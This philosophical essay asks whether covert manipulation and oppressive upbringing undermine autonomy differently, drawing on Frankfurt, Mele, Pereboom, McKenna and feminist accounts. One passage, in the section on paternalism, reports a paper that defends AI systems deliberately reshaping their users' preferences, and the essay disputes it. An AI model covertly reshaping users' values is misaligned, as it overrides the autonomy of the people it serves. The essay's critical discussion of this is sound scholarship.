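# Covert manipulation and social conditioning: do they affect autonomy differently?

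## What the two kinds of influence are, and what autonomy requires

A person is autonomous when she governs her life by motives and values that are her own. Nobody chooses all of her values independently, so a theory of autonomy has to explain how a value that came from outside can become a person's own, and what can prevent this. Philosophers have often tested their theories on stories of covert manipulation, in which someone secretly replaces another person's values. Most readers conclude that the victim no longer governs herself. An oppressive upbringing can leave a person with exactly the same values as the victim of manipulation, but there is less agreement about its effect on autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* reports that even feminist philosophers disagree over whether people who grew up that way have diminished autonomy at all.

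### Ines and Vera

Two hypothetical women illustrate the comparison. The first, Ines, is an independent adult with a career, firm opinions and a marriage in which she and her husband bargain over most things. One night while she sleeps, someone who wants her to be more compliant secretly alters her brain. She wakes up wholeheartedly preferring to put her husband's wishes first. This preference doesn't seem odd to her, and when she thinks it over, she approves of it.

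Vera has the same preference, holds it just as strongly, and approves of it just as firmly. Her family, school and church taught her from early childhood that a good wife defers. Nobody planned how Vera would turn out, and those who taught her were passing on what they themselves believed. She resembles the Deferential Wife, a much-discussed character of the philosopher Thomas Hill.

Neither woman is frightened or secretly conflicted, so any difference between them must lie in how they came to be this way or in their surroundings, and there are at least six possibilities.

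| Difference | Ines | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| A planner | Someone aimed at this result | Nobody aimed at it |
| Secrecy | She does not know that anything happened | The teaching went on in the open |
| Speed | One night | Her whole childhood |
| Earlier values | The change overwrote values she already had | She had no earlier values on the matter |
| Developed capacities | She could already assess and reject values | Her capacities grew up alongside the preference |
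| Alternatives nearby | She has friends and colleagues who live differently | Almost every woman she knew lived this way |

Each of the six needs its own test, because they occur together in this pair of cases but can occur separately in others. A brain injury can change someone's values overnight without anyone planning it. A sect can plan a child's education in detail and do so openly. It is also not obvious that all six count against Ines, since she has visible alternatives, an advantage Vera lacks.

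### Autonomy, freedom and responsibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, which concerns a person's ability to act on her desires, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are independent and authentic. Even if Ines can do everything she now wants to do, we can still worry that her desires may not be her own.

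The same entry distinguishes basic autonomy, the status of an independent person who can speak for herself, from an ideal that few people, if any, attain. The standard for basic autonomy has to be one that most adults meet. So Vera can't fall short of it merely because other people gave her her values, since everyone gets values that way.

Autonomy can also be local or global. A smoker who cannot stop may lack autonomy over cigarettes and still be an autonomous person. The question about Ines and Vera starts as a local one because it concerns a single preference. But a preference for putting someone else first affects most of what a wife does all day, so the question also bears on global autonomy.

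To be morally responsible for an action is, roughly, to be a fitting target for responses such as resentment, gratitude or indignation because of it. John Martin Fischer (2010), in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, describes the literatures on responsibility and autonomy as having similar analyses and objections but oddly little contact. He holds that responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for autonomy, mainly because of weakness of will. Someone who acts against her own considered judgment can do so freely enough to be responsible, yet it is doubtful that she is governing herself.

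Garnett similarly argues in *Freedom and Indoctrination* that an agent whom a powerful being designed for a purpose may be a fair target for praise and blame and still lack something valuable, independence from another's will. An agent may also be autonomous without being responsible. Susan Wolf's character JoJo takes over the values of his father, a sadistic tyrant, so completely that many readers excuse him, but his cruelties may still be the product of his own agency. If that reading is right, Fischer is wrong to make responsibility a condition of autonomy. *The misguided marriage of responsibility and autonomy* offers a further abstract argument that people conflate the two because acting autonomously on one occasion seems closely tied to responsibility for that act, whereas being an autonomous agent overall requires more.

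So a verdict about blame does not automatically settle whether someone is autonomous. On Fischer's view, we cannot infer that she is autonomous because she is to blame, though we can infer that she is not autonomous because she is not to blame. Even the second inference fails if JoJo is autonomous but excused. This matters because the most famous stories of engineered agents, Alfred Mele's and Derk Pereboom's, figure mainly in the debate about responsibility. Talbert observes in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* that realistic cases of childhood abuse or corrupting surroundings often give way to fanciful ones in that debate. Cases like Vera's come mostly from feminist work on autonomy. Some of the apparent contrast between the two women could therefore arise because philosophers have tended to ask about blame in cases like Ines's and about self-government in cases like Vera's.

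### Four kinds of theory

On a structural theory, autonomy depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together now, not on where they came from. In the best-known version, Harry Frankfurt's, people have first-order desires, such as the desire to smoke or to please a husband, and also desires about those desires. When a person wants a particular first-order desire to move her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. She acts freely when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. In his later work, her commitment to that desire must also be wholehearted, meaning that she has no reservations and feels no reason to go on deliberating. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* gives the standard objection that a hypnotist could tamper with the higher-order desires as well, and nothing in the theory would distinguish the result from self-government.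 Ines is such a case. Her desires fit together as well as Vera's do, so both women pass Frankfurt's test.

A historical theory makes autonomy depend partly on how a person came to have her attitudes. In John Christman's version, it matters whether she would have resisted the development of a desire had she attended to it. Ines seems an easy case, since before she went to bed she would have resisted the change. Vera's case is harder. She did not control the process that formed her preference, but no child does, so the historical condition must exclude what happened to Ines without also excluding an ordinary childhood. Whether Vera counts as autonomous then depends on the condition's exact wording. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that a person may endorse a desire yet reject the means by which others forced her to develop it, so the theorist has to decide which of the two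 reactions counts.

Theorists also disagree about whether autonomy depends on the content of a person's values. Procedural theories set conditions on how a person forms her values or reflects on them, but not on what the values are. They can be structural, like Frankfurt's, or historical, like Christman's. Their appeal is that they keep governing oneself distinct from governing oneself well. Marilyn Friedman accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of religious norms of marriage that she deeply cares about can be autonomous, though less so than a woman who rejects such norms. Uma Narayan requires even less, counting a choice as autonomous if the chooser is a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody literally coerced her. Vera's choice counts as autonomous by this standard. Taken literally, the standard seems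 to count Ines's choice as autonomous too, since nobody coerced her and she reasons as well as she did the day before.

A substantive theory builds some value into autonomy itself. Strong versions limit what a person can autonomously prefer. They count a preference for subservience as non-autonomous because of its content, whoever holds it and however she acquired it, so neither Ines's preference nor Vera's is autonomous. Weak versions don't limit content directly but require certain attitudes towards oneself, such as self-respect or trust in one's own judgment. If the two women regard themselves in the same way, the result is again the same for both. Critics usually object that strong versions reserve autonomy for ways of life that the theorist already approves of. Defenders usually reply that a purely procedural account cannot explain why autonomy is worth having.

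Some theorists base autonomy entirely on a person's external circumstances. Marina Oshana requires real power over the important matters of one's life, and Susan Brison requires a wide enough range of significant options. These conditions can distinguish the two women, but only by their present circumstances, and Ines is quite possibly the more autonomous by that measure because she still has a profession and friends who live differently. The view that Ines is worse off because of what happened to her requires a historical theory of some kind. Several theories can support the view that the two women are alike, but anyone who holds it must also decide whether both are autonomous or neither is.

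### Manipulation and socialization

Manipulation has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three groups: influence that bypasses reason (including hidden influence), trickery, and pressure short of coercion. All three have trouble with familiar examples. Nagging and guilt trips are not hidden, and peer pressure need not involve a trick. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen conclude that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. Comparing Ines with Vera requires only the narrower notion of covert manipulation, which is influence by another agent that changes someone's attitudes without that person's knowledge.

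The entry also contrasts the ordinary manipulation of daily life with the global manipulation common in writing on free will, where someone reprograms all or most of a victim's mental states. Ines's case fits neither kind neatly, because the method is extraordinary but leaves most of her mind unchanged.

Socialization is the process by which people, especially children, take on the values and norms of those around them. Everyone goes through it, and much of it is deliberate. Garnett raises this as a problem for anyone who blames the planner alone, because parents and teachers intentionally shape children who never consented, and we do not normally think this destroys the children's freedom as adults.

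Oppressive socialization teaches members of a subordinated group to accept or want their subordination. In *Socialization and Psychological Autonomy*, Tracie Mahaffey distinguishes two worries about such socialization. The first is hard social determinism, the view that society fixes all our values, so nobody is autonomous about them. The second, more modest worry is the one that bears on Vera, and it is how to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate social influence in a principled way. Mahaffey answers that oppressive norms undermine autonomy only sometimes, either through the way a person acquires them or by interfering with skills that autonomy requires.

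Whether oppressive socialization is itself a form of manipulation depends partly on how much intention manipulation requires. If the influencer must mean to lead the target astray, Vera's sincere teachers did not manipulate her. Marcia Baron requires only that the influencer aim to get someone to do what the influencer wants and be reckless about how. For Michael Klenk, it is enough to influence a person while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to her, and some of Vera's teachers might well meet that standard. Marxist accounts of ideology and false consciousness also describe something that clearly resembles manipulation but has no single manipulator. The definitions here leave open whether Vera's upbringing was manipulation, because answering that question either way requires an argument.

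### Paternalism and stated preferences

Judging that someone lacks autonomy changes what other people may do to her, because autonomy protects people from paternalism, that is, from having their choices overridden for their own good. If Vera's preference is not her own, relatives, doctors and officials gain a reason to discount what she says about her marriage, and the same applies to a great many people from conservative religious homes. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". But taking Vera's contentment as good evidence that the arrangement suits her is also a harmful mistake, because an unjust arrangement can then go on looking like something that everyone involved has chosen.

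The same difficulty faces anyone who relies on what people say they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI systems that shape their users' preferences, cites feminist and critical race scholarship against taking preferences at face value under structural inequality. These include preferences about work, care, obedience and speaking up for oneself. The paper compares them to smoking and substance use, which public health bodies already try to change, and describes such preference shaping as a necessary response to distorted preferences. A distorted history is not enough to justify that conclusion, because a preference may have a bad cause without anyone else having the standing to replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the danger that claiming people's choices are undermined will become a way of undermining their choices, especially for people outside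 the elite.

The remedies differ as well. Reversing the alteration would give Ines back the values she held the day before. Vera has no earlier outlook to return to, and if someone secretly replaced her preference with a better one, she would be in much the same position as Ines is now.

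## Thought experiments in which values are secretly installed

### The hypnotist problem

Suppose a hypnotist wants a man to give away his savings and implants a desire to do so. On Frankfurt's theory, the man acts freely only if he also wants this desire to move him, so the hypnotist implants that second-order volition too. The man must also be wholehearted, so the hypnotist removes his doubts and changes any other attitudes that would conflict with the gift. The man now meets every condition in the theory while doing what the hypnotist planned.

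Adding more conditions of the same kind would not help, for a reason that Gary Watson gave in 1999 and Mele discusses in a 2016 article on engineered agents. Watson was writing about compatibilists, who hold that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Any conditions a compatibilist sets for free agency could be met in a deterministic world, and a powerful enough being could deliberately bring them about by setting up the right past. The same holds for a structural theory of autonomy. Its defender can either accept that a manipulator could produce an autonomous person or add a condition about the past, which makes the theory historical. Frankfurt accepts that a manipulator could produce an autonomous person. Mele argues for a condition about the past, and his main evidence is a series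 of stories about people who are alike in the present.

### Ann and Beth, Chuck and Sally

In Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, Ann and Beth are philosophers at the same university. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented but puts many other things ahead of philosophy, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has psychologists find out which values motivate Ann. Brainwashers then secretly give Beth the same values and erase her competing ones. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm, but she endorses it on reflection, just as Ann endorses hers.

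Mele gives Ann and Beth the same values, talents and results of reflection, so a structural theory has to treat them alike. Anyone who thinks that only Ann is autonomous about her work must explain the difference by the women's pasts. The story was originally about autonomy, but it is easily adapted to questions about blame. In Cyr's version, from *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, Beth is a student whose professor has her brainwashed into caring more about her studies. She skips a camping trip, and Cyr asks whether her friends may blame her for it.

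Mele's later pair of cases is about responsibility from the start. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals but sometimes felt guilty or squeamish, so he freely chose to harden himself by being cruel more often, until he had no mercy left. One day he stalks and kills a homeless man. Sweet Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth, and seriously hurting anyone has never been an option for her. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George. On reflection she finds that the desire fits her values, sees no good reason to resist it, and kills him that afternoon. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, expect many readers to hold Chuck responsible and to excuse Sally.

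To show that Sally's excuse doesn't depend on her being unable to help herself, Mele tells another version (in which he calls her Beth) where both killers can still show mercy. He still blames only Chuck, because Beth's ability to show mercy comes entirely from the implanted values. He would judge differently if she had kept enough of her old values to overcome the desire to kill.

He also reverses the story. Manipulators make Chuck as kind as Sally for one day, and he works on a housing project for the poor, buys about fifty boxes of Girl Scout cookies and takes them to a homeless shelter. Mele gives him no moral credit. If Mele is right, we can't explain the verdict on Sally by supposing that evil values kept her from seeing moral reasons, because the kind Chuck does see them. But De Marco and Cyr cite philosophers who think Chuck deserves praise.

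These pairs are less useful for judging an upbringing than they seem. Sally got her values from manipulators, whereas Chuck got his through long effort. A reader who excuses only Sally could be responding to the manipulation or to her having done nothing to become a killer. If the lack of effort counts, Vera is in the same position as Sally, since she did not build her preference either. The story of Ann and Beth has a similar gap, because Mele stipulates that Ann is autonomous. A direct comparison of manipulation with upbringing would set Sally beside someone whose parents had raised him to be a killer, and neither pair includes such a person.

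### Ernie and the citizens of Walden Two

In Mele's story of Ernie, the manipulator acts before Ernie has any values to overwrite. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic world, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Because she knows the complete state of the world and its laws, she can work out that a zygote with a particular makeup, placed in a woman named Mary, will grow into a man whose action will bring the event about. She assembles that zygote. Ernie grows up mentally healthy, with excellent self-control and sound judgment. Thirty years later he deliberates, decides that a certain action is best, and does what Diana intended.

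Mele uses the story to state an argument against compatibilism:

1. Ernie is not responsible for anything he does.
2. As far as responsibility goes, there is no significant difference between the way his zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic world.
3. So nobody who develops from a normal zygote in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

To support the second premise, Mele imagines Bernie, who develops from an identical zygote conceived in the ordinary way and lives exactly the same life as Ernie. Neither man had any say over his zygote, his surroundings or the laws of nature, so it is hard to see how Diana's purpose could make one of them responsible and the other not. Mele also makes Diana insane, so that we can't excuse Ernie by passing all the blame to her.

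Ernie's case is one of original design, which fixes what a person will do before that person has any values or capacities. Sally's is one of mid-life manipulation. Mele thinks compatibilists should say that Ernie is responsible, although Mele excuses Sally. Ernie and Bernie both had no control over their beginnings, but Chuck helped to form his own values, whereas Sally had no part in forming her new ones. A verdict on Ernie therefore doesn't settle whether Sally is responsible. Vera is more like Ernie than like Sally because her preference didn't replace anything, but unlike Ernie, she had no designer.

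Robert Kane's example falls between surgically implanted values and an ordinary upbringing. Kane distinguishes constraining control, which forces people to act against their will, from covert non-constraining control, which gets them to want what the controller wants, so that they feel they have made up their own minds. His example of covert control is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Its founder, Frazier, explains that members can do whatever they want, but that conditioning since childhood has led them to want only what they can have. There is no coercion or punishment, and Frazier calls the community "the freest place on earth".

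McKenna recounts in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* how Kane uses the novel against Frankfurt. The citizens are wholehearted, and their desires match their second-order volitions, so on Frankfurt's theory they could hardly be freer. Kane holds that their wills are still not their own, because their conditioners created their purposes.

Walden Two conditions its citizens through a kind of education rather than brain surgery, so they resemble Vera more closely than any of Mele's characters do. Kane's term doesn't cover Vera, since it requires a controller who plans what she will want. But he also complains that the citizens are not the original creators of their own ends, which is also true of Vera and anyone else raised by parents. If that is the main problem, the conditioners only illustrate something that affects all of us. But if the problem depends on the conditioners, we can learn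 little from the example about an upbringing that nobody designed.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom connects brain control to upbringing step by step. In each of his cases Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons, and in each he meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character and not from an irresistible desire. He wants to have the desire that moves him. He would have chosen differently in some situations where the selfish reasons were different, and he can usually regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, reproduces the versions that Pereboom published in 2001, which run as follows:

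- Case 1: Neuroscientists created Plum and can control him with a radio-like device. They press a series of buttons just before he reasons about White, which makes his reasoning selfish, and they produce his mental states from moment to moment.
- Case 2: Neuroscientists created Plum but cannot control him directly. They have programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, and in his present circumstances this makes it inevitable that he will kill.
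- Case 3: Plum is an ordinary human being. The rigorous training practices of his home and community made him exactly as selfish, at an age when he was too young to prevent or alter them.
- Case 4: Plum is an ordinary human being who grew up in normal circumstances. He is just as selfish, and determinism is true.

Critics objected that Plum in Case 1 is so thoroughly controlled that he isn't acting at all. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) quotes the newer wording of the case, in which the scientists press a button once to strengthen a selfish tendency Plum already has. He would not have killed White without this intervention.

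The argument has the following steps:

1. Plum is not responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between Case 1 and Case 2 could explain why he would be responsible in Case 2 but not in Case 1.
3. No such difference exists between Case 2 and Case 3.
4. No such difference exists between Case 3 and Case 4.
5. So Plum is not responsible in Case 4.
6. Plum in Case 4 is like anyone else in a deterministic world, so if determinism is true, nobody is responsible.

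Buckareff puts the three no-difference claims into a single premise. Separating them is useful because only premise 3 equates technology with upbringing. Matheson defends this premise by describing conditioning as "effectively a sort of programming, except that it is spread out over time". Training and programming make Plum equally selfish, and he could not have stopped either. If nothing else matters to responsibility, premise 3 is true.

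But the two cases also differ in other ways. A child trained over many years can usually ask questions, disobey, and notice that other families live differently, while someone whose brain is programmed has none of these chances. Pereboom excludes most of them by stipulating that Plum was too young to prevent or alter his training. That is legitimate in a thought experiment, but we can't infer from it how much room real children have to question or resist their training.

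Case 3 also differs from ordinary socialization because a community with rigorous training practices is normally trying to produce a certain kind of person, so Matheson counts Plum as a victim of manipulation by other agents in Cases 1 to 3. Socialization need not have any such aim, and Vera's had none. She belongs somewhere between Case 3 and Case 4, so nothing about her follows from premise 3 alone.

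Pereboom thinks purpose makes no difference. He replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that arose by chance, and finds that Plum still does not seem responsible. He thinks the best explanation for all of these verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined what he did.

That explanation is too broad for anyone who thinks that oppressive upbringings do special damage. If Vera is not responsible for her preference because forces beyond her control determined it, then a woman whose parents taught her to insist on equality is not responsible for hers either. Pereboom's argument treats Ines and Vera alike only because it treats everyone alike. It also concerns responsibility rather than autonomy. A parallel argument about autonomy would start from the claim that Plum lacks autonomy in Case 1 and conclude that nobody in a deterministic world is autonomous. Someone who uses "autonomous"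 for a status that most adults have, whether or not determinism is true, would have to reject one of the steps.

We also have reason to doubt that determinism explains our reaction. Mele revises the story of the kind woman turned killer to include a slight chance that the brainwashing would fail to implant the values at full strength, or that she would have a breakdown before acting on them. He expects that most readers who excused her before will still excuse her, although nothing determined that she would kill. De Marco and Cyr summarize a related dilemma from Stephen Kearns. If the manipulation is what makes Plum not responsible, he differs from an ordinary person in a way that matters. If it isn't, the argument should work just as well with examples without manipulation, but Kearns finds that such examples do not produce the same reaction.

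### Accepting that the manipulated person is responsible

A compatibilist can reject premise 1 and hold that Plum is responsible even in Case 1. Philosophers call this the hard-line reply because it goes against most people's first reaction. Frankfurt holds without reservation that if someone wholeheartedly endorses the desire he acts on, and the desire fits into his mind well enough, then "it really does not matter how he got that way". He accepts that even a person whose entire character was newly created by a manipulator would be responsible for acting on it. He argues that circumstances beyond our control form all of us, and that it is irrelevant whether they are natural forces or another person's designs. In an earlier passage that De Marco and Cyr quote, he says much the same about autonomy, so on his view the different histories of Ines and Vera don't make either of them less autonomous.

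Mele grants Frankfurt's premise that circumstances beyond our control shape us, but replies that it doesn't follow that we control none of our circumstances. A recovering alcoholic may well have a say in whether he will be within reach of a glass of whiskey in a few minutes. In the 2016 version of the story, the kind woman had been a petty and somewhat cruel teenager who worked hard to improve, while Chuck did nothing to earn his day of kindness. Frankfurt can answer that both are responsible for their kind deeds, and that she, unlike Chuck, is also responsible for having become kind. Mele admits that he has not ruled out a good defence of this position.

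Talbert reaches a hard-line conclusion by a different route. On his account, we blame people for the ill will their actions express. If a woman with implanted values injures someone out of malice, she has treated her own desires as more important than her victim's welfare, and the victim can reasonably resent this wherever the malice came from. This is a plausible account of blame, but it does not help much with Ines's autonomy, because we can tell from her behaviour how she regards her husband's wishes without knowing whether the value behind it is her own. In a 2017 paper that De Marco and Cyr report, Fischer suggests that readers of these stories detect a loss of autonomy and mistake it for a loss of responsibility. If he is right, the hard-line reply can be correct about blame while Ines still lacks autonomy.

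Michael McKenna's version is more cautious and runs Pereboom's argument backwards. He begins with Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary adult who can feel guilt, pride, resentment and gratitude. Someone undecided about determinism should assume neither that this Plum is responsible nor that he isn't. According to Pereboom, nothing relevant changes from one case to the next, so the same uncertainty must carry over to Case 3, then Case 2, and finally Case 1. McKenna concludes only that it is unclear whether Plum is responsible when the neuroscientists control him, which is enough to put premise 1 in doubt.

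Pereboom answered that someone who is still inquiring should use clear cases to judge unclear ones. Most people find Case 1 clearer than Case 4, so it ought to change her mind about Case 4. McKenna concedes that it should change her mind somewhat, but he argues that ordinary cases are also evidence and deserve more weight. His reason is that we learned to use the concept of responsibility among people shaped by their genes and surroundings, and our judgments become less reliable as we consider people less like them, such as a man controlled by scientists.

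McKenna gives the ordinary case of a woman whose early childhood was dominated by a parent's slow death during the harsh first years of chemotherapy. She came to believe that life should not be wasted. She did not choose this outlook, yet she regards her history as a source of her freedom, and most people would agree with her. Pereboom accepts that denying her responsibility counts against his view.

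If McKenna is right, the no-difference premises don't settle whether Vera is autonomous. Someone certain that Ines lacks autonomy can use them to conclude that Vera lacks it too, but someone certain that Vera has it can conclude that Ines does as well. The conclusion depends on which judgment we trust more at the start, and our judgments about real childhoods vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes Watson's discussion of Robert Harris, who callously murdered two boys. Many readers become ambivalent about blaming Harris when Watson recounts the abuse, cruelty and youth detention centres of his early life, although nothing in the story suggests that he was incapable of responsible action. Harris had no more control over his childhood than McKenna's woman had over hers, so something else must explain our different reactions, perhaps the cruelty of Harris's treatment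 or the kind of man he became.

### Conversion, parenthood and other sudden changes

People's values sometimes change abruptly in ordinary life. Nomy Arpaly points to religious conversions, the birth of a child and hormonal changes, which can alter what someone cares about without her planning or wanting it. In a passage that Cyr quotes, Arpaly holds that some conversions are as unbidden and irrational as Beth's, and that the converts can explain them no better than Beth could. Yet we still treat converts and new parents as responsible for what they do. McKenna thinks such examples are the best support ordinary intuition can give for the claim that a manipulated person may be responsible.

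According to McKenna, Mele answers that people who remain free through such a change can accept or reject it. A new convert can discuss her doubts with friends, attend services for a month and then stop going. A father who finds that he no longer cares about his career can ask himself whether to go along with that. McKenna replies that some changes give the person no such opportunity, and that we often still hold her responsible.

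Mele also denies that ordinary conversions are radical enough to refute him. He agrees that someone who suddenly converts from atheism to theism, or the reverse, can remain a responsible agent. But his opponents need to show that a person could undergo a change like Sally's, brought about in the same way, and still be responsible for what she did next. A real case Mele cites seems to count against them. A brain tumour turned a man into a pedophile, and the pedophilia disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour. Nobody had planted those desires in him, but it would be strange to treat them as his in the same way as values he had held all his life.

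Neither side has shown that sudden changes of value always leave people as free as they were, or that they never do. Whether someone stays as free seems to depend on how much of their earlier self survives and can respond to the new values. Ines's manipulator changed a single preference, and she still has her career, her friends and most of her opinions. If these give her grounds for reconsidering her new deference, she is closer to a convert than to Sally, and the case against her autonomy is weaker than it first looked. If the manipulation also disabled everything that could have counted against the new preference, she is much more like Sally.

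### Denying that the cases are alike

A compatibilist can instead agree that manipulation removes responsibility but deny that ordinary causes do the same. This soft-line reply rejects one of the no-difference premises. De Marco and Cyr sort most such replies into two families, one based on the manipulator's role and the other on bypassing, which means producing an attitude without engaging the person's capacities to assess, accept or reject it.

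The usual objection to both is that an opponent can rewrite the story to remove the proposed difference. A storm that changes a woman's values overnight involves no manipulator, and Diana finishes her work before Ernie has any capacities to bypass. McKenna therefore advises compatibilists not to rely on soft-line replies. He thinks these replies may succeed against one story after another, but eventually someone will devise one in which the victim meets every condition compatibilists have proposed.

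This is a serious problem for anyone who has to defend compatibilism against every possible example. We don't have to do that to compare Ines with Vera. A difference between them can matter even if a more unusual case lacks it, just as a doctor can tell two patients apart by a symptom that a third doesn't have. We only need to know whether the difference exists between their lives and whether it matters to autonomy.

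Which step a soft-line reply blocks also matters. Buckareff argues that Plum performs no intentional action in Case 1, because the causal path to his decision runs through the neuroscientists' intentions. He compares this with a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intentions and produces the matching movements himself, so that how the patient's body moves is up to the neurophysiologist. If Buckareff is right, the argument fails between Case 1 and Case 2, and we learn nothing from that failure about whether early programming resembles a strict upbringing.

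Michael Bratman's theory blocks a different step by basing self-government on policies and plans that tie a person's life together over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a manipulator who breaks these ties also destroys responsible agency, but that a sufficiently careful programmer could build the plans in from the beginning. By this measure, a large overnight change does harm that an upbringing doesn't, which separates Sally from Vera. But it doesn't separate Vera from the programmed Plum of Case 2, so those who are confident that Plum lacks autonomy in that case still need to say how Vera differs from him.

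Some philosophers treat responsibility as a matter of degree. Patrick Todd argues that an opponent of compatibilism needs to establish only that Ernie deserves less blame than usual. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that a compatibilist can accept that determinism reduces blame without removing it. De Marco and Cyr describe views on which victims of mid-life manipulation are responsible, but less so than other people. On views such as Friedman's, autonomy also comes in degrees, so Ines and Vera could both have lost some of it, though not necessarily the same amount. Pereboom's premises do not allow for differences of degree, because they concern only whether Plum is responsible.

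### From installed values to real upbringings

A structural theory of autonomy is a claim about every possible person, so one convincing counterexample refutes it, even a far-fetched one. If Ann is autonomous about her work and Beth is not, history matters at least sometimes. But it doesn't follow that every history outside a person's control damages autonomy, or that Vera's history does.

Mele's own principle shows how large the gap is. In Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, he holds that someone is not responsible for an action if four conditions are met:

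1. For years the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent, suddenly and radically changed them so that the action became attractive.
4. The new values either left her unable to refrain or were the only source of her ability to do so.

Sally meets all four conditions, but Vera does not meet the first because she never had contrary values for anyone to change. Mele presents the conditions as sufficient but not necessary for losing responsibility, so his principle doesn't imply either that Vera is responsible or that she isn't. He avoids using children as counterexamples because they have no long-standing values to reverse.

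In one thought experiment, Mickey is a nice little boy who is about to perform the first action for which he could be responsible. Manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a little rascal, and the next morning he is gleefully unkind to a playmate. McKenna has argued that how similar children acquire their starting values doesn't matter, since those values are a matter of luck in any case. He thinks the content of the values does matter, because some may be so objectionable that they impair a child's moral agency.

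Mele thinks it would still be unfair to blame Mickey. The boy had already learned a little from the consequences of his own behaviour, which gave him modest control over what he valued, and without the manipulators he would probably not have been unkind. This disagreement is closer to Vera's case than the stories about adults are, although Mickey, unlike Vera, had earlier values of a sort. If McKenna's idea extends to autonomy, we should ask whether deference itself impairs a child as an agent, whoever taught it. If Mele's idea does, we should ask how much Vera could shape her own values as she grew up.

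Readers may also react more strongly to manipulation for reasons that have little to do with autonomy. In *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, Björnsson observes that an overnight reversal of values is so remarkable that we naturally treat it as the explanation for whatever follows. The person's own will then looks like only one link in the causal chain, and she no longer seems to blame. When he focuses on what she could still have chosen, he finds her partly blameworthy, and respondents in a survey that Mele reports were also divided. An upbringing has no single event that could draw attention away from the person, so part of the difference in how we see Ines and Vera may come from how noticeable the causes are. Björnsson allows that the reaction also has some basis, since implanted selfish values may reduce what others can fairly demand of someone.

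Philosophers also disagree about what prompts the reaction. According to Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, opponents of compatibilism attribute it to the victim's lack of ultimate control, while many compatibilists attribute it to damage to her psychological capacities. These explanations have different consequences for upbringing, because every child lacks ultimate control over how she is raised, but only some childhoods damage a person's ability to think and choose.

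Philosophers who invent these cases can rule out such damage by stipulation. Pereboom tells us that Plum responds to reasons, and we accept it because he invented Plum. Vera's firm approval of her preference is also stipulated. In a real woman with her history, approval might hide fear or a habit of not asking what she wants, or it might be genuine. To find out, we would have to know what happened when she questioned her parents as a girl and what she would lose by disagreeing with her husband now.

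## Cases of oppressive upbringing and what philosophers conclude from them

The standard examples of oppressive upbringing don't involve brain surgery, and some describe real people. The examples differ in ways that limit what we can conclude from judging any one of them.

### The people in the examples

Thomas Hill invented the example of the Deferential Wife. She dresses to her husband's taste, entertains the guests he chooses, has sex when he wants it, and is willing to move to a new city so that he can take a better job. She doesn't do this in exchange for his deference on other matters or as a means to happiness, though she is happy. She seldom forms interests or ideals of her own, and she treats the few she has as less important than his. Yet in a passage that Wilson (2020) quotes in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect*, she agrees with feminists that women are at least the mental and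 physical equals of men. She still believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family.

In *Servility and self-respect* (2012, first published in 1973), Hill asks whether servility is a moral vice, as arrogance is, even if the servile person gives up only her own interests. Later writers made Hill's deferential wife a test case for theories of autonomy, and they usually attribute her deference to sexist socialization. But the description they quote doesn't mention her childhood. We could add either Vera's upbringing or Ines's night to it without changing the rest, so a verdict based on the description alone doesn't apply to either history in particular.

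Paul Benson's example, also invented, is an eighteen-year-old student who does excellent work, has many friends and leads an active life, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. On the usual reading, she has absorbed the fashion industry's idea that a woman's worth depends on her appearance. Unlike the Deferential Wife, she doesn't obey any particular person.

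The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Martha Nussbaum's account of the real case of Vasanti, one of the poor working women in India who stayed with abusive husbands. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something a woman has to put up with once she has left her own family and depends on a man. She was resigned to her situation but did not approve of it.

The Sufi Pirzadi women are also a real case. According to The Daily Star's *Trapped in the darkness of purdah*, their families look after the shrine of the saint Nizamuddin Auliya near Delhi, and Patricia Jeffery studied them in her book *Frogs in a Well*. The women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, reports that many of them complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather, trip into drains, and look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has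 deprived them of education, and they call themselves frogs in a well. But for many of them the burqa is part of who they are, and it marks their higher standing relative to other Muslim women. It also lets a woman slip off to the cinema while her husband thinks she is at the bazaar.

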